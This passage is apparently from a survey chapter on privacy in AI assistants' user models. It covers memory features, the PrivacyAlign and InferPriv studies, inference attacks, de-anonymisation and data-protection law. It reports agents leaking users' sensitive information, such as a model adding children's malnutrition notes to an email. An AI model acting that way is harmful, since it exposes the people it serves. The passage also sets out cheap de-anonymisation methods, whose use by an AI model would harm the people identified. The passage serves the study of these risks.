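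Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier notes may also influence the wording or content of later ones. In the audit, the average word overlap between a note and its context rose from 70% to 84% when they added notes from past conversations to the comparison. Some of that rise must come from having more text to match, so it doesn't establish how often earlier notes influence later ones. When they do, a user who deletes the original note may leave behind the later notes that drew on it.

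None of the audit's published notes has a confidence score like those in the General User Model. "User likes Nirvana" has the same form as a fact the user stated outright, so nothing marks it as a guess when the model reads it later. A note such as "asked once for bands like Nirvana" would be almost as short and much harder to misuse.

### What viewing, editing and deleting can fix

Users can usually correct an error easily if they can see it. Claude lists its notes by topic, and an edit applies to all later conversations. Gemini users can rewrite their memory summary or tell the assistant "I don't like golf". ChatGPT users can make corrections in the chat or in the memory summary, and ChatGPT sometimes lists its sources below an answer. This list helps most when a note is wrong, because the user finds out about the note when it causes a problem.

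However, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, and that the sources under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Zaman and Hoque add that the new default view does not show individual entries, which both audits depended on, and that, as far as they know, current data exports no longer contain them. The change helps keep ChatGPT's memory current, but it also makes that memory harder for users and researchers to inspect.

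In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person writes that they had used the saved notes as a "lightweight configuration layer" and found it very disruptive when a summary replaced them. For that purpose, a list that changes only when the user edits it is better than a summary that updates automatically, even if the list goes out of date.

Deletion takes more work than correction because the same fact may be stored in several places. To remove something from ChatGPT's memory completely, the user has to delete the saved note and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the summary, other chats, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. In Gemini, deleting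 an email from a connected account may take days to have any effect.

Users who know in advance that they don't want a conversation remembered can use a temporary chat, which all three companies offer (Anthropic calls it incognito). This doesn't help with remarks that seemed harmless when they made them. Zaman and Hoque recommend a short notice whenever the assistant stores something about health, with buttons to undo or edit it. In their trials, ChatGPT did not always show its existing notice when it saved a memory. Claude shows a notice each time it saves something on a sensitive topic, though it does so only for people who have agreed to let it save such information.

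Dash and colleagues also tried intervening even earlier, with a tool called Attribution Shield that predicts what ChatGPT might store from a message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged nearly all the new versions less revealing, and the researchers considered the answers still useful about nine times out of ten. So for most of these messages, ChatGPT could give a good answer without learning that the user was asking about themselves.

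## Keeping a learned profile private: PrivacyAlign and the law

An agent can also harm its user by sharing accurate information about them with the wrong person. Suppose it knows from the user's email that they have an illness, and a new hospital appointment clashes with a meeting at work. The agent has to confirm the time with the hospital and ask the employer to move the meeting. It may mention the illness to the hospital but not to the employer, who only needs to know when the user is free.

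The fact is the same in both messages, so the agent could not use a list of secrets to decide what to do. Contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, provides a way to judge the flow of information instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, describe each flow by five parameters.

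| Parameter | Message to the clinic | Message to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user's agent | The user's agent |
| Recipient | The clinic | The user's manager |
| Type of information | The illness | The illness |
| Terms of sharing | In confidence, for treatment | To find a new time for a meeting |

The first message fits the norms of medical care, but the second breaks the norms of most workplaces. If the user had asked the agent to apply for sick leave, telling the employer something about the illness might be appropriate.

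Zhang and colleagues propose that agents learn each user's privacy preferences through the assistance game. The agent starts with a prior over how much the user minds each kind of information flow, then updates it after each of the user's reactions. They have not tested the idea, and privacy mistakes are hard to undo. A user can cancel a wrong flight booking but can't make a manager forget what they have read, so the agent can't safely learn by sending messages and waiting for complaints. It needs reasonable defaults from the start.

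### Asking 599 people what counts as a leak

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people what an agent should keep private, whereas most earlier tests relied on language models or word matching to decide. The researchers had language models write 1,350 scenarios in which an agent reads emails, files and its memory of the user, then sends a message or posts something. They kept only scenarios in which a simple agent had leaked something, so the leak rates below are probably higher than in everyday use.

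For each scenario, participants compared two responses. They marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, chose the better one and explained why. The 599 participants supplied 3,516 annotations.

In one scenario, an aid worker asks the agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. One response contained only that information, while the other added medical notes, including measurements that showed malnutrition in the children. All three participants who judged the pair preferred the first. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same task, it included the medical notes too.

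Participants often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Question about each response | Participants agreed | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it leak something? | 78% | about 51% | 0.56 |
| Does it leave out something needed? | 76% | about 72% | 0.12 |

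Participants marked only about one response in six as leaving something out. Two people who marked responses at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time, so the 76% shows little agreement beyond chance. Participants also did not see the documents the agent had read, so they could usually notice an omission only if the other response included the missing detail.

Automated judges disagreed as well. When four recent models judged leaks, the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.47. It rose to 0.71 when the models were also given people's annotations of two other responses to the same scenario. Because judges can agree and still be wrong, Tamber and colleagues compared the models' judgments with their own careful labels for 60 responses.

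| Who judged | κ for leaks | κ for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Models without annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Models with annotations of the other response | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| The majority of participants | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The annotations brought the models closer to the human majority, though 60 responses is a small sample. The method also works only for scenarios that people have already judged, so it can help researchers evaluate agents, but an agent can't use it to check a new email.

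The researchers then used the annotations to train small open models. Each model wrote four responses to each scenario, and a frozen copy of the model, with people's annotations in its prompt, compared the responses in pairs. Reinforcement learning favoured the responses that won. Very short responses lost points, because otherwise a model could avoid leaking private information by saying almost nothing.

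| Model | Leaked | Left something out | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B after training | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Training halved Nemotron's leaks without increasing its omissions, although the model still left something out in half of its responses. Using a separate reward model that had learned to predict participants' judgments reduced leaks slightly further, to 27.8%, but raised omissions to 62.4%. The annotation-based training also cut Nemotron's leak rate on an outside test, PrivacyLens, from 49% to 38%.

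A simple instruction to protect privacy worked well for the larger models. It cut GPT-5.5's leaks to 14.5% and Claude's to 22.8%, but Claude then left something out in 16.5% of responses.

Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based on many people's judgments can't match any individual exactly. For example, some people tell their coworkers about an illness and want their agent to share that information too. Training can supply a sensible default, but the agent still has to learn how its user's preferences differ from that default.

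### What a message reveals without stating it

PrivacyAlign mainly concerns facts that an agent states, but a reader can also infer facts that nobody has stated. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. One user had complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed them in Melbourne, where that manoeuvre is common.

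The researchers determined the correct answers themselves, sometimes using a web search, so the 85% measures how often the models agreed with careful human readers. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers. They could still infer many attributes after commercial software removed personal details, because dialect and other clues remained.

An agent can produce such clues while trying to help. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. The agent asks the travel coordinator for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator can guess the condition from these requests.

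The coordinator can apply Bayes' rule to the agent's message, just as the agent applied it to the traveller's past booking. Suppose 6% of guests have diabetes.

| Request | Likelihood with diabetes | Likelihood without | Posterior for diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.79 |
| "Does the room have a fridge?" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

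The user finds out about the fridge either way, but the second request reveals much less. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of wording.

The researchers tested five models on 950 cases that combined invented people, sensitive attributes and routine requests. None of the requests required the agent to act on the sensitive attribute. A second model read only the agent's reply and was allowed up to three guesses about the user. The researchers took the rate at which this second model named the sensitive attribute and subtracted the rate at which it did so when the agent's memory contained nothing about that attribute.

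| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

The privacy prompt nearly eliminated direct statements in three of the models but left many clues. The prompt barely reduced usefulness. GPT-6.1 Sol met all the user's relevant requirements in 94.8% of replies, compared with 95.1% under the ordinary prompt. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the clues.

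These rates are higher than a single reply would give, because the researchers sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. They also instructed the guessing model to look for private attributes, which a hotel clerk has less reason to do.

Deleting the name of a condition from memory did not stop the agent from revealing it. Huang and colleagues removed words such as "diabetes" from the records but kept details such as insulin purchases. With the privacy prompt, the guesser identified the attribute from GPT-6.1 Sol's replies on its first attempt in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% with the original records. A user who deletes one note about an illness may therefore leave enough evidence for the agent to reveal the illness.

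People object to some inferences about them but not others. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their conversations. Participants reacted more with curiosity than distress, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some inferences misrepresented them, and others were correct but private. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's own company doing so. The study was small, but its result fits contextual integrity, since how acceptable an inference was depended on who received it.

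### From an anonymous profile to a name

Removing the user's name from a profile does not necessarily hide who they are. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks were enough for an outsider to find 99% of subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%.

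Picking one subscriber out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, and an obscure film supplies more of them than a popular one. The researchers' program gave each film this weight:

weight = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it)

A film with 100 ratings therefore counted 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The program reported a match only when the best record scored well above the second best. The researchers compared the data with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database, which let them identify known users and uncover their apparent political preferences. People with unusual tastes are the easiest to identify this way, and they also get the worst recommendations from collaborative filtering.

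That method needed two sets of ratings to compare, but language models can identify people from ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

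These people had not tried to hide their identity, so they were easier to find than most anonymous users. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, using transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. By their own judgment, the agent correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists they tried.

An agent can also build a person's profile from public sources, starting with little more than a name and affiliation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that did this with over 90% accuracy. Each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3.

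An assistant's memory can contain far more clues about its user than a forum account. Removing names is therefore not enough protection when a method copies other users' records into a prompt, as one did in the PersonalLLM experiments.

### How other people's data exposes someone who shared nothing

An agent can infer a fact that a person has kept out of every record. Suppose many users who ask for aisle seats, decaffeinated coffee and pasteurised cheese have told an agent that they are pregnant. The agent can then predict that another user who asks for the same things is pregnant. Staying silent does not protect that user, because the agent learned the pattern from other people. Withdrawing the user's own data would barely change the pattern.

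Even someone who has never used a service can appear in other people's data. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, found that members' friendships and email contacts were enough to deduce many of the relationships between non-members. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) used data from the social network Friendster to predict the sexual orientation of people treated as non-members, using only information about the members who had them in their contact lists.

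An agent with access to an inbox has similar material. If the Lisbon traveller emails a friend about an illness, the friend's agent can add the illness to a profile of the traveller, who never agreed to use that agent. The traveller has no settings page where they can find or delete the information.

### What the safeguards cost

Processing data on the user's device, as Coco does when it watches the screen, keeps the raw records away from the provider. But a personal computer or phone can usually run only a smaller model. In PrivacyAlign, the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron avoided both leaks and omissions in 32.6% of responses after training, about half of GPT-5.5's rate. A local model could thus protect the user from the provider but be worse at deciding what to tell the employer. One compromise is to let a local model handle private details and send only part of the task to a stronger model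 in the cloud.

Collecting less data protects against both inference and re-identification, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In the 1,000-person study, twins given a random fifth of the interview were nearly as accurate as twins given all of it. The loss is greater when the task depends on a missing detail. For example, an agent without access to medical notes won't know to ask about a fridge. The agent could instead keep the notes but filter them for each task. Huang and colleagues suggest such filtering because the leaks in their study came from memories the tasks did not need, but they did not test it.

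Rewriting a message removes details before it leaves the user's control. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes browser extensions that highlight possible disclosures so that users can delete or generalise them. The Attribution Shield goes further by proposing a new wording. Dash and colleagues report that over 94% of its rewritten queries prevented ChatGPT from attributing sensitive information to the user, but this overstates what they tested. GPT-4o only chose which of two wordings was less tied to personal actions, so a rewritten query could pass and still reveal a lot.

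Most of the rewritten queries still led to useful answers, but rewriting is likely to reduce usefulness more when the question is about the personal details themselves. General advice on quitting cannabis may be enough for most people, but someone asking about their own test results needs an answer about those results.

Differential privacy protects people whose data a system combines with other people's. It adds random noise so that including or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. For a method *M*, two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person, and any set of results *S*:

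P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. Suppose an agent counts how many past travellers preferred direct flights. With ε = 0.5, a standard method adds an average error of 2 to the count. That hardly matters in a count of 700, but it matters a lot in a count of five people who share a rare preference, so the loss of accuracy mainly affects users with unusual preferences.

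Differential privacy also does not prevent the pregnancy prediction, because the pattern remains even if any one person leaves the dataset. It does not stop an agent from revealing its own user's secrets in an email either. Monteiro and colleagues similarly note that neither differential privacy nor removing personal details can fully address the risks of inference.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A profile without a name can still count as personal data. Under the regulation's preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that others are reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account cost and time. More supposedly anonymous data therefore falls within the law when a $4 search can replace hours of skilled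 work. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed applying this test separately to each organisation, so the same profile could be personal data for one company but not for another.

| GDPR rule | What it means for a user model |
|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | People can obtain a copy of their personal data, as the participants in the ChatGPT audit did |
| Accuracy and correction (Articles 5 and 16) | An organisation must keep personal data accurate, and people can have errors corrected |
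| Special categories (Article 9) | An organisation may not use data on health, religion or sexual orientation without an exception such as explicit consent |
| Profiling (Article 4) | The definition includes using personal data to predict someone's preferences, interests or health |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | People have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |

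The rule on automated decisions will rarely affect a flight booking, but it could apply if a lender used an agent's profile to refuse someone a loan. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) deals with inferences more directly. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an article for the law firm ZwillGen, the act treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information and gives people a right to correct inaccurate data. In the article's example, a user with a gluten allergy asks the assistant to find a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant concludes that the user is no longer allergic. Loomba and Leong describe this as an accuracy problem under both laws.

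The GDPR has no equally explicit rule on inferences, and the court's decisions do not settle every case. In 2014, it held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. In 2017, it took a broader view and held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. An agent's note that a named user prefers direct flights resembles the examiner's comments, so it is probably personal data too. It is less clear whether patterns learned from many people, or a set of unnamed weights like PReF's, are personal data before anyone applies them to an individual.

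It is also unclear how strongly data must suggest a sensitive attribute to receive special protection. In 2022, the court held that the special categories include data that reveal sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of a partner. A preference for low-salt meals might hint at high blood pressure, but many healthy people have the same preference. If every such clue counted as health data, an agent might need explicit consent to remember its user's food preferences.

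Correction is difficult for a different reason. A user can say whether "The user likes Nirvana" is right or wrong, but a GUM proposition that the user needs a suit, with a confidence of 0.4, also expresses the agent's uncertainty. A user who already owns a suit can ask the agent to remove the proposition, but 0.4 may have been a reasonable estimate from the evidence the agent had.
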